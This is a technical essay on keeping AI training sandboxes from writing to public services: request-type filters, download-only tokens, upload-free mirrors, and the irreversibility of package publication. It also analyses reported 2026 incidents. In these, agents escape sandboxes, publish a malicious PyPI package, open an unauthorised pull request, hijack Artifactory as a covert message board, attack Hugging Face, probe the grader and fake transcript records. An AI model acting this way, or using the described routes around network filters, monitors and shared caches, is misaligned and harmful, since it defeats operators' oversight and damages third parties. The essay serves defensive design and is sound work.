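An operator can go further and allow only GET and HEAD requests. OpenAI has offered Codex users a similar setting for when they turn on internet access. The table shows the effect on common commands, assuming the host list also includes Docker Hub. "Passes" means the request reaches the service, which may still refuse it for lack of a token.

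| Command | Host list only | Host list, GET and HEAD only | The same, plus POST to `git-upload-pack` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install from PyPI | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Upload to PyPI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `npm install` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `npm publish` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| `git clone` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| `git push` | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Download a container image | Passes | Passes | Passes |
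| Upload a container image | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Git is the awkward case because it uses POST for both downloads and uploads. To clone a repository, it sends a GET request to learn which branches exist, then a POST request that lists the commits it wants. A rule that blocks all POST requests therefore blocks clones as well as pushes, and the operator has to add an exception for the path that clones use.

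Git's developers named the two services from the server's point of view, so `git-upload-pack` sends data to the user and `git-receive-pack` takes data from the user. An operator who blocked every path containing "upload" would stop clones and let pushes through. Some Git servers also put the service name in the query string, the part of an address after the question mark, so a rule that blocks paths ending in `git-receive-pack` would miss pushes to those servers. It's safer to block every POST except those to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, though some clones will then fail.

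Git LFS, an extension that stores large files outside the main repository, starts both downloads and uploads with a POST to the same address, and the two differ only by a word in the request body. An operator can allow these POST requests and still block the PUT request that normally sends the file afterwards. After an install, npm sends a list of the packages in a request body to check them for known security problems. A rule that allows only GET and HEAD would block this check but not the install.

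An ordinary firewall can't apply any of these rules, because HTTPS encrypts the request type and the path. The rules require a gateway that decrypts traffic, such as Cloudflare's. Programs that carry their own list of trusted certificates will fail behind such a gateway until someone changes their settings.

The filter also relies on GET requests being read-only. Most servers follow that convention, but nothing enforces it. Some websites make requests to other sites on a visitor's behalf, so a GET request to one of them can cause a write elsewhere. The filter therefore works much better with a short list of known hosts than on the open web.

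The list of permitted request types should also be short. On 5 and 6 July 2026, OpenAI restricted which types of request agents could send to Artifactory, but by 8 July agents were leaving notes there again, this time as the names of folders they created. OpenAI doesn't say which types it had blocked. Besides GET and POST, some file servers accept request types for creating folders or moving files, and an operator who lists only the forbidden types can easily forget those.

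A read request also sends information out, because its address can contain a message. OpenAI found agents in training that passed notes to one another in web addresses.

A filter that allows only GET requests also doesn't prevent harmful reading. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that couldn't reach the made-up target of a hacking exercise and scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet instead. It broke into one company's application partly by reading credentials from a debug page the company had left exposed. The filter would probably have let the model read that page.

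### Download-only tokens and no tokens

If an upload request gets through the network, the registry still checks the token, so the operator can give the sandbox a token that permits only downloads. npm lets users limit an access token to reading and to particular packages. Hugging Face has read tokens, and its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (July 2026) announced a read-only preset for fine-grained tokens. Docker's *Level Up Security with Scoped Access Tokens* describes a read-only token and a narrower one that covers only public repositories. PyPI downloads don't require a token, so a PyPI token in a sandbox is useful only for uploading.

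Docker Hub applies the limit through the tokens it issues. Before an upload, the client requests a token from Docker's token server to pull from and push to a named repository. The server issues a token covering only the requested actions that the account is allowed to perform. If the account may only pull, the client gets a pull token without an error, and the registry then rejects the push. Tokens last 60 seconds unless the server sets a longer time, so a leaked token can be used only briefly.

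A download-only token can still expose private material. A Hugging Face read token gives access to every private repository its owner can read, including those of the owner's organisations. If a developer put an employee's read token into its sandboxes, an agent could download the company's private models and, if it had any other way to send data out, leak them. Docker's public-only token and Hugging Face's fine-grained tokens avoid this.

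For public packages, the simplest choice is to give the sandbox no token. The registries then reject uploads because they can't identify the sender. The sandbox also loses access to private packages and to the Hugging Face models and datasets that require approval, and it may face tighter rate limits as an anonymous user. A caching proxy that holds a download-only token can make up for much of this.

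Neither choice prevents an agent from getting a token elsewhere. Agents did this in two of the 2026 incidents described below, one by registering an account and others by using tokens they found on the internet. Rules about the operator's own tokens don't cover these, so the operator has to limit their use by controlling which services agents can reach.

Hugging Face lets anyone who finds an exposed token cancel it with a single request, even without rights over the account it belongs to, and the owner gets an email. This helps only if someone reports the token before an agent uses it.

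Some training tasks, such as teaching an agent to release a package, may need real publishing commands. npm has a type of token that can only submit a version to a waiting area, where a maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication. For training, though, a private test registry that the operator deletes afterwards makes more sense.

### A server that takes no uploads

Most of these difficulties disappear if the sandbox can reach only the operator's own server, because the operator decides which requests that server accepts. A PyPI mirror made of plain files behind a web server cannot receive packages. For container images, the Open Container Initiative requires every registry to support downloads but only recommends support for uploads, so a download-only registry complies with the standard. A Git server's administrator can switch off the push service, and the server must then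 respond to a push with "403 Forbidden", so the agent can at least recognize that a rule blocked the push and not an outage.

The operator has to check this setting because a sandbox may upload packages to the same place it installs them from. According to npm's manual, `npm publish` sends packages to the public registry unless the user has set another one. In a sandbox that installs from a mirror, it therefore sends the agent's package to the mirror. Python's standard upload tool, twine, ignores pip's settings and tries `upload.pypi.org`, which the firewall blocks.

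A mirror that accepts a package an agent uploads keeps it off the public internet but may pass it to other rollouts. According to velodex's *Publish packages*, the server takes no uploads until the operator sets an upload token. Its example of a server with uploads enabled serves uploaded packages and cached PyPI packages from one address. On such a server, one agent's half-finished package could be installed in every sandbox that requests a package of the same name. Those rollouts would then fail or succeed for reasons unrelated to their own work.

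An operator can allow downloads without uploads, at least in the server's ordinary functions. This requires a server with uploads switched off and a firewall that blocks all other connections. It's much harder when the sandbox connects directly to the public registries.

### Why a publication is hard to undo

A sandbox disappears when its rollout ends, along with any damage the agent did inside it. But a package the agent publishes is on a server that the operator doesn't control, and registries restrict its publisher from removing or changing it. They do this because if a version disappeared or changed, every project that depends on it could break or silently start running different code.

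| Registry | Removing a release | Reusing it | The name afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | The project's owners can delete files, releases or the whole project | PyPI never accepts the same file name twice | Anyone can register the name of a deleted project |
| npm | Within 72 hours if no other package depends on it; later only if it also had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner | npm never accepts the same version of a package twice | The package can't have new versions for 24 hours after a full removal |
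| Go module proxy | The author can mark a version as withdrawn, but the proxy normally keeps its copy | A changed file fails the check against a public record of hashes | The name is the address of the author's repository |

npm recommends a milder step for packages that don't qualify for removal. The owner can mark the package as deprecated, and everyone who installs it then sees a warning. That keeps other people's builds working, but it also leaves an agent's mistaken package available for download indefinitely.

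npm also makes it easier for a program to publish than to delete. It offers tokens for automated work that skip two-factor authentication. Such a token can publish a new version directly, unless the owner has limited it to the waiting area, but npm rejects it for deletions. If an agent published something by mistake with one of these tokens, a person would have to remove it.

Once the owners of a PyPI project delete it, someone else can register the name and publish new code under it. If an agent had published a package that other people had started using, deleting the whole project could expose those users to code from whoever registers the name next. The owners can avoid this by deleting the files and keeping the project.

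Go works differently because authors don't upload to a central registry. An author publishes a module, Go's term for a package with versions, by tagging a version in a public Git repository. When someone first requests that version from Google's public proxy with an ordinary GET, the proxy fetches it and normally keeps a copy, so that builds still work if the author later deletes the repository. An agent that had pushed a faulty module to a public repository could therefore leave a lasting copy on the proxy just by testing whether the module installs.

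None of these rules cover copies that other people hold, such as those in caching proxies, dated snapshots and StableBuild's archive. Deletion also doesn't help machines that have already run the code, as the npm worm of 2025 showed.

### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported agents that wrote to public services they had no permission to change. The reports describe what happened and, in varying detail, how the agents got out. Nobody has rerun any of these events with a download-only mirror in place, so we can only infer whether one would have stopped the agents.

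Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a package on PyPI during an evaluation of its hacking ability. The model had to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional firm's network, in an environment supplied by an outside company, Irregular. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, it had direct access, and neither company knew.

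The model found that the made-up firm's setup instructions for new developers included a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the firm's machines would install it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address. The model tried and failed to obtain a phone number before it found an email provider that didn't require one.

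PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware by installing them. The model hadn't known that this company existed, but it received the company's credentials from the package and used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the servers' genuine security certificates. A gateway that decrypts traffic to filter it by request type presents its own certificate to every program, which gives an agent the same reason to think that nothing it reaches is real.

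Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found six that led to unauthorised access. Those six runs made up three incidents, only one of which involved publishing a package. The rate of unauthorised access is low, but it can't be applied to ordinary training, where nobody asks the model to break into anything.

A download-only mirror would very probably have prevented the publication if a firewall had blocked everything else. To publish, the model had to reach an email provider, PyPI's website and PyPI's upload host, and a mirror would not have given it access to any of them. Adding a mirror while leaving the unnoticed internet access open would not have prevented the publication. The decisive safeguard would have been a test of the network from inside the sandbox, like the one that exposed Amazon's mislabelled sandboxes. Anthropic lists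 careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that opened a public pull request on GitHub during an internal evaluation. OpenAI reports this among the problems that emerged during limited internal use of the model. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had achieved a significant improvement by finding a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update.

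The model was instructed to post the results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit them as a pull request. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up on the pull request at that point, but this one searched for a weakness, found one after an hour, and used it to reach GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already read it, and closing it could not undo that. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest, used the idea in one of them. The harm was slight compared with that of the malicious package, and the contest arguably gained from the disclosure.

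A download-only mirror probably wouldn't have stopped this model, which got around a stricter rule in its sandbox. OpenAI doesn't say which component had the weakness, so a simpler setup might have lacked it, but there's no evidence either way. GitHub tokens may have mattered more. Opening a pull request takes a GitHub account, and OpenAI doesn't say how the model got access to one. If the sandbox held a token with write access, leaving it out might have kept the results private even after the model reached the internet.

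The assignment also required an upload, because posting to Slack sends data out. An operator can allow that without opening the network by giving the agent a separate tool that runs outside the sandbox and can post only to one channel. The conflicting instructions are a separate problem. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and trained them to do better, but it doesn't say whether forgetting contributed here.

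On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote to Hugging Face through WebCache, OpenAI's controlled route to web content. OpenAI describes the activity only as a research workload and does not say whether it was training or evaluation. It has found no evidence connecting the activity to the July attack.

At 19:50 UTC, agents requested the same file from two Hugging Face datasets. Fourteen minutes later, WebCache logged a commit that added a file to a repository on Hugging Face, the earliest case OpenAI can confirm of its agents writing a file to an outside platform. The agents then created a private dataset, followed by a relay, a small web application hosted on Hugging Face that forwarded their requests to other sites. The relay was working by 20:53, and a minute later they used it to search Google for the same file. They also requested access to two restricted datasets. For the writes, the agents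 used other people's Hugging Face tokens, and they had found six such tokens exposed on the internet.

If WebCache had accepted only GET and HEAD requests, it would probably have stopped the commit, the new dataset and the first relay. OpenAI hasn't published which types of request WebCache accepted, but these writes got through. The same rule would also have blocked the agents' download requests at 19:50, because Git LFS sends those as POST requests. An operator who wants agents to fetch datasets this way would need to make an exception for those POST requests.

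If a package mirror had replaced WebCache, the agents would have had no ordinary route to Hugging Face. Adding a mirror alongside WebCache would have made no difference, because the writes didn't go through the package server. OpenAI now plans to bar high-risk workloads from the live internet and let them use only a cached service, for particular workflows that need it. Other research workloads will be able to fetch live pages through that service only on a case-by-case basis.

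## Whether the proxy itself can be trusted as a boundary

Blocking uploads at a package server protects outsiders only while the operator controls the server. OpenAI lost that control between May and July 2026, when agents exploited several flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

### From the first internet access to the removal of Artifactory

The dates below come from the account that OpenAI published in August 2026. A dash means that OpenAI reports no response at that point.

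| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | – |
| 27 June | Probed the research network for open services | Investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4 July | Made so many requests that Artifactory went down | Opened a security incident and took the server offline the next day |
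| 6 July | Tried to reach outside addresses and failed | Brought a rebuilt server online without the shared credential |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Regained administrator access and moved into OpenAI's cloud systems | Stopped the evaluation, blocked access to Artifactory and then removed it from the environment |

OpenAI's best chance to stop the sequence came on 27 June. Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access the day before, and over the following week they installed plugins that let them run their own commands on the server.

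The outage finally drew attention, and responders restoring the server found an account, repositories and plugins that agents had created. OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the credential its workloads shared, blocked the functions agents had exploited and limited the types of request sandboxes could send. The new server went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server went online, agents reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project.

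According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board during the rebuild, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. They therefore repaired a server without knowing that agents had been using it to pass on what they learned.

On 9 July, two agents, working separately, gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. The second tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The controls did allow a connection to Artifactory, which had internet access, and the agent got out that way.

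Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face production workers that process datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. A day later OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

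OpenAI made the connection only after its own systems raised an alert on 19 July. Agents running a different internal model had found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. They used it to become administrators again, moved from the server into the surrounding cloud environment and read 956 stored secrets. During the clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages.

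### The count by METR and Redwood Research

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the July runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. The agents that used it exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

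The agents wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret string that counts as proof of success. They didn't submit it because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject a string they hadn't earned. OpenAI had no such check, so the string would have passed. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but expected the results to help the whole group.

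OpenAI meant to isolate the sandboxes from one another, but they all used the same Artifactory server. METR notes that Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, and agents could see what others were downloading before any had posted a message on the board. As a result, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the rest, which a lone agent has no reason to do.

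A shared cache that sandboxes can browse has this weakness even if the software has no flaws. An operator could give each run its own cache and accept more downloads from upstream, or use a server that returns files by name and shows nothing else. Neither removes every trace that one sandbox might leave for another, but either would have made the July board much harder to find.

The investigators had limited access, spending six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first internet access in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Nearly all of their data came from 7 July onwards. The investigation also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for repair.

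METR's investigators couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read, and left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes and couldn't rule out that the agents had misled the investigators. In about 7% of the transcripts, the original agents had faked some of the recorded commands or outputs, though every fake that METR found was a small test. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important apart from what the report marks.

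The counts are still fairly reliable. They come from a copy of the message board, and the investigators could trace well over 95% of a random sample of 100 messages to agents in their set. The explanations of motive depend more on the AI analysis. OpenAI is almost the only source for the proxy's history outside those 18 days, although it says it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

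### The dispute over the cause

One explanation is that OpenAI confined the proxy badly. Shea-Blymyer has complained of sloppy evaluations, and the record supports the complaint. Many workloads shared one credential, the server could contact sites that no package manager needs, and the run continued after responders had correctly described the problem. It is only a partial defence that nobody knew about the flaws, because a firewall can limit the proxy to a few registries whether or not anyone knows how an agent might take it over.

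GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) makes a more general argument. It says operators usually judge each allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it, and should also consider what the service behind the entry can reach, because an agent that takes over the service gains all its connections. OpenAI similarly concluded that cutting off direct internet access isn't enough when workloads can exploit a shared service that has it.

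This argument applies most strongly to caching proxies, which must contact upstream to fetch anything new. A mirror made of stored files has no internet connection for agents to exploit. But it may still have internal connections, and on 19 July agents used the Artifactory server to get into OpenAI's cloud systems. An operator who chooses a mirror for safety should therefore put it on its own machine, with no stored secrets and no route to other internal services.

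The third explanation is the model's training. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that the July agents had been in training while the earlier message board and the internet access through Artifactory existed. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began with an official collaboration tool, which taught agents that working together helps.

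An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this explanation. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated in at least one run or that a review had found open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to third parties. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

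The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can be enough to produce such behaviour, but not that it did so at OpenAI. Another language model simulated every tool the agents used, and no ordinary training mix consists entirely of flawed environments. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it uses to argue that its own quality control was worthwhile. It does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

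OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The July attack may well have needed all three. But agents got through or took control of Artifactory in May, June and July, and the last takeover involved a different model, so "rare" describes the attack on Hugging Face better than it describes the proxy's failure.

The explanations are compatible. A model with better training might never have attacked the server, and a better-confined server would probably have kept this model off the internet. Confinement is safer to rely on when choosing how to supply packages, because it doesn't require knowing what the model has learned. The training explanation adds a reason to test the package route before a run starts, because a model rewarded for getting through it may look for similar openings in later environments.

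### JFrog's response and GitLab's advice

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that the flaws affected self-hosted installations like OpenAI's, that JFrog released fixes for all customers, and that quick repair is now the leading factor in security. It recommends JFrog's own cloud service, where the company can patch every customer at once, and says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

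JFrog doesn't say when its two-day count starts, and the claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline. Agents first got through Artifactory on 26 May, six weeks before OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog. If the count starts when responders opened their incident on 5 July, the two days end on the evening of 7 July. About four hours later, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. Patches help against known flaws, but these agents kept finding new ones.

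JFrog also attributes the agents' shared memory to an upload credential that OpenAI had left behind. That may be true of the May and June board, but OpenAI had withdrawn the credential before the July board appeared, and agents could write to the July board with ordinary install permissions.

GitLab's post makes four recommendations. It came out two weeks before OpenAI's full report and describes an escape within the first hour of a test, so it doesn't account for the weeks of earlier probing. OpenAI's timeline gives some idea of how much each recommendation would have helped.

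GitLab advises operators to block every function of the proxy that an installing client never uses, such as administration and configuration. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked only the functions that agents had already exploited, and the agents found others. Blocking everything unnecessary would have left them much less to try. But operators can't block the functions that installs depend on, and on 13 July agents took over the server through its package processing. Operators can at least switch off the package formats that no task needs.

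Following the advice to limit the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves would probably have made the biggest difference, because the bug tracker that agents reached on 8 July isn't a registry. A firewall outside the proxy has to enforce the limit, since an agent with administrator access could change the proxy's settings. The limit also doesn't protect the registries themselves. If an operator allowed Hugging Face as a source of models, a compromised proxy could still contact Hugging Face, which these agents attacked.

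GitLab also recommends monitoring. Install traffic is repetitive, so long connections, large outbound transfers, strings of requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative function should trigger an alert. There was plenty to detect at OpenAI. The part of the cache that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries, and METR's impression from a first inspection was that, leaving the messages aside, fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. But the alert of 27 June shows that detection isn't enough unless someone then stops the run.

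The last piece of advice is to treat any service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the open internet. That means giving each workload its own credentials, installing updates promptly and keeping valuable secrets off the machine. OpenAI's shared credential and the key material in a readable cache would both have failed that standard.

### From hacking evaluations to ordinary coding tasks

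Most coding rollouts are very different from ExploitGym. It had many unsolved tasks, OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, and the main model had been trained to be highly persistent. Anthropic says that hacking evaluations are unusually likely to produce such misconduct, because they favour persistence and creative ways round obstacles and because developers run them many thousands of times. The rate of misconduct in ExploitGym is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in bug fixing.

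The spreadsheet and protein-file cases from May apply more directly, because both arose in training and a coding agent that can't find a dependency is in a similar position. The agent may also have as little supervision, since OpenAI says that research workloads often run without the safeguards it uses in products.

Skill matters as well as motive. The spreadsheet agent failed to exploit Artifactory, while the hacking agents succeeded many times. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 GPUs running for twelve and a half days. A long training run could give ordinary agents a comparable amount of computing, though spread over tasks that rarely reward an attack. The risk should grow as coding models get better at finding flaws, even if their tasks stay the same.

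Hacking agents can also harm ordinary rollouts that share their server. From 9 July, agents tampered with Artifactory's cache so that a request for a trusted container image could return an image of their own. OpenAI found no sign that any workload used the substitute. If one had, it would have run code written by another agent, and the operator could not have trusted its result. The July outage must also have stopped installs for any other workload that relied on the server. Running hacking evaluations on a separate package server, or without one, would be an easy way to avoid both problems.

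### What replaced the old design

In response, OpenAI moved all the workloads in its container service to lightweight virtual machines on 20 July and at first blocked all their outbound network access. In an August post, it said that it had also paused frontier-model runs that could execute code in its research clusters, and that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delay.

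OpenAI's long-term design assumes that agents will eventually break some part of it. High-risk or untrusted code has to run in a virtual machine, which, unlike a container, has its own kernel. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each restrict the network separately. An agent that takes over its own machine might change the rules there, but the cluster's rules are outside the machine. OpenAI also added controls that should stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own limits or opening new routes.

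An agent can still reach and attack the cached internet service that replaces live access for high-risk work, so GitLab's argument applies to it too. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service these workloads can still reach.

By November, the ban on live access covered frontier training in general. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company considers this the responsible approach and has cut the entire cluster off from the internet. A caching proxy inside such a cluster can't fetch packages from the internet, so they have to come from task images, copies made earlier, or a service outside the cluster, which would need the same protection as Artifactory did.

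OpenAI's decision to give up live access after its proxy failed twice is some evidence against trusting a proxy as a boundary, because OpenAI also had to give up the newest packages and realistic setup tasks. A developer with weaker models and only bug-fixing tasks might reasonably decide differently, but it would be relying on its models staying weak.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's own incidents that summer involved open internet access rather than a broken proxy, but it changed its systems partly because of what happened at OpenAI. It concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer, the configuration of each environment, and also needed to harden the sandbox itself.

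It paused hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. For evaluations, it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe aggressively or escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Training needed a modified version, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier flags it could learn to avoid detection. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remain paused until they have a manual review or an updated classifier.

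Other changes date from an earlier security drive that began in April 2026. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify one another's identity and retired shared internal services. It doesn't say whether the retired services included a package server. After the incidents, it searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case where a model had broken through the sandbox to outside systems. Models had used various misconfigurations, but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox by doing so.

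Anthropic now recommends that outside organisations testing its models without the usual hacking safeguards use a sandbox that can connect only to the model's own service, with the access keys stored elsewhere. This rules out a package proxy, so testers have to install everything beforehand. Anthropic also advises them to have the model try to escape before the evaluation starts, confirm that each task is solvable, and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

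Anthropic went beyond network rules to address the training explanation. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and checked them all. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and faulty configuration, and reinstated them only after repair. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in training too long.

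### Testing the new boundary

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns host names into addresses. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

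A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A *safety case* is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls this a goal and concedes that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

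The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports guidelines under which developers should repeatedly set models from the current training run to attack the sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure, and every service a model could touch, such as the internet cache. Developers should also store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which would have spared METR some doubt about faked records. An operator can run the same kind of test on a package mirror or proxy by giving a capable model access to it, asking the model to get out, and fixing the weaknesses it finds before training begins.

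OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a new "offline world" for training and how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack it. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. One round of fixes would therefore not have justified much confidence, and OpenAI now repeats the attacks continuously. It also says that the July incident showed why sandboxing alone isn't enough.

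The other layer is monitoring, which OpenAI tested by replaying the July records through its new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The interval suggests that OpenAI counted from the escape on the night of 9 July, rather than from when agents regained internet access three days before the breach. OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of escape would be.

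Half an hour is quick for a human response, but an agent can do a lot in that time, and someone or something still has to end the run after the alert. Anthropic's classifier for evaluations is designed to avoid this delay by blocking the action before alerting a person.
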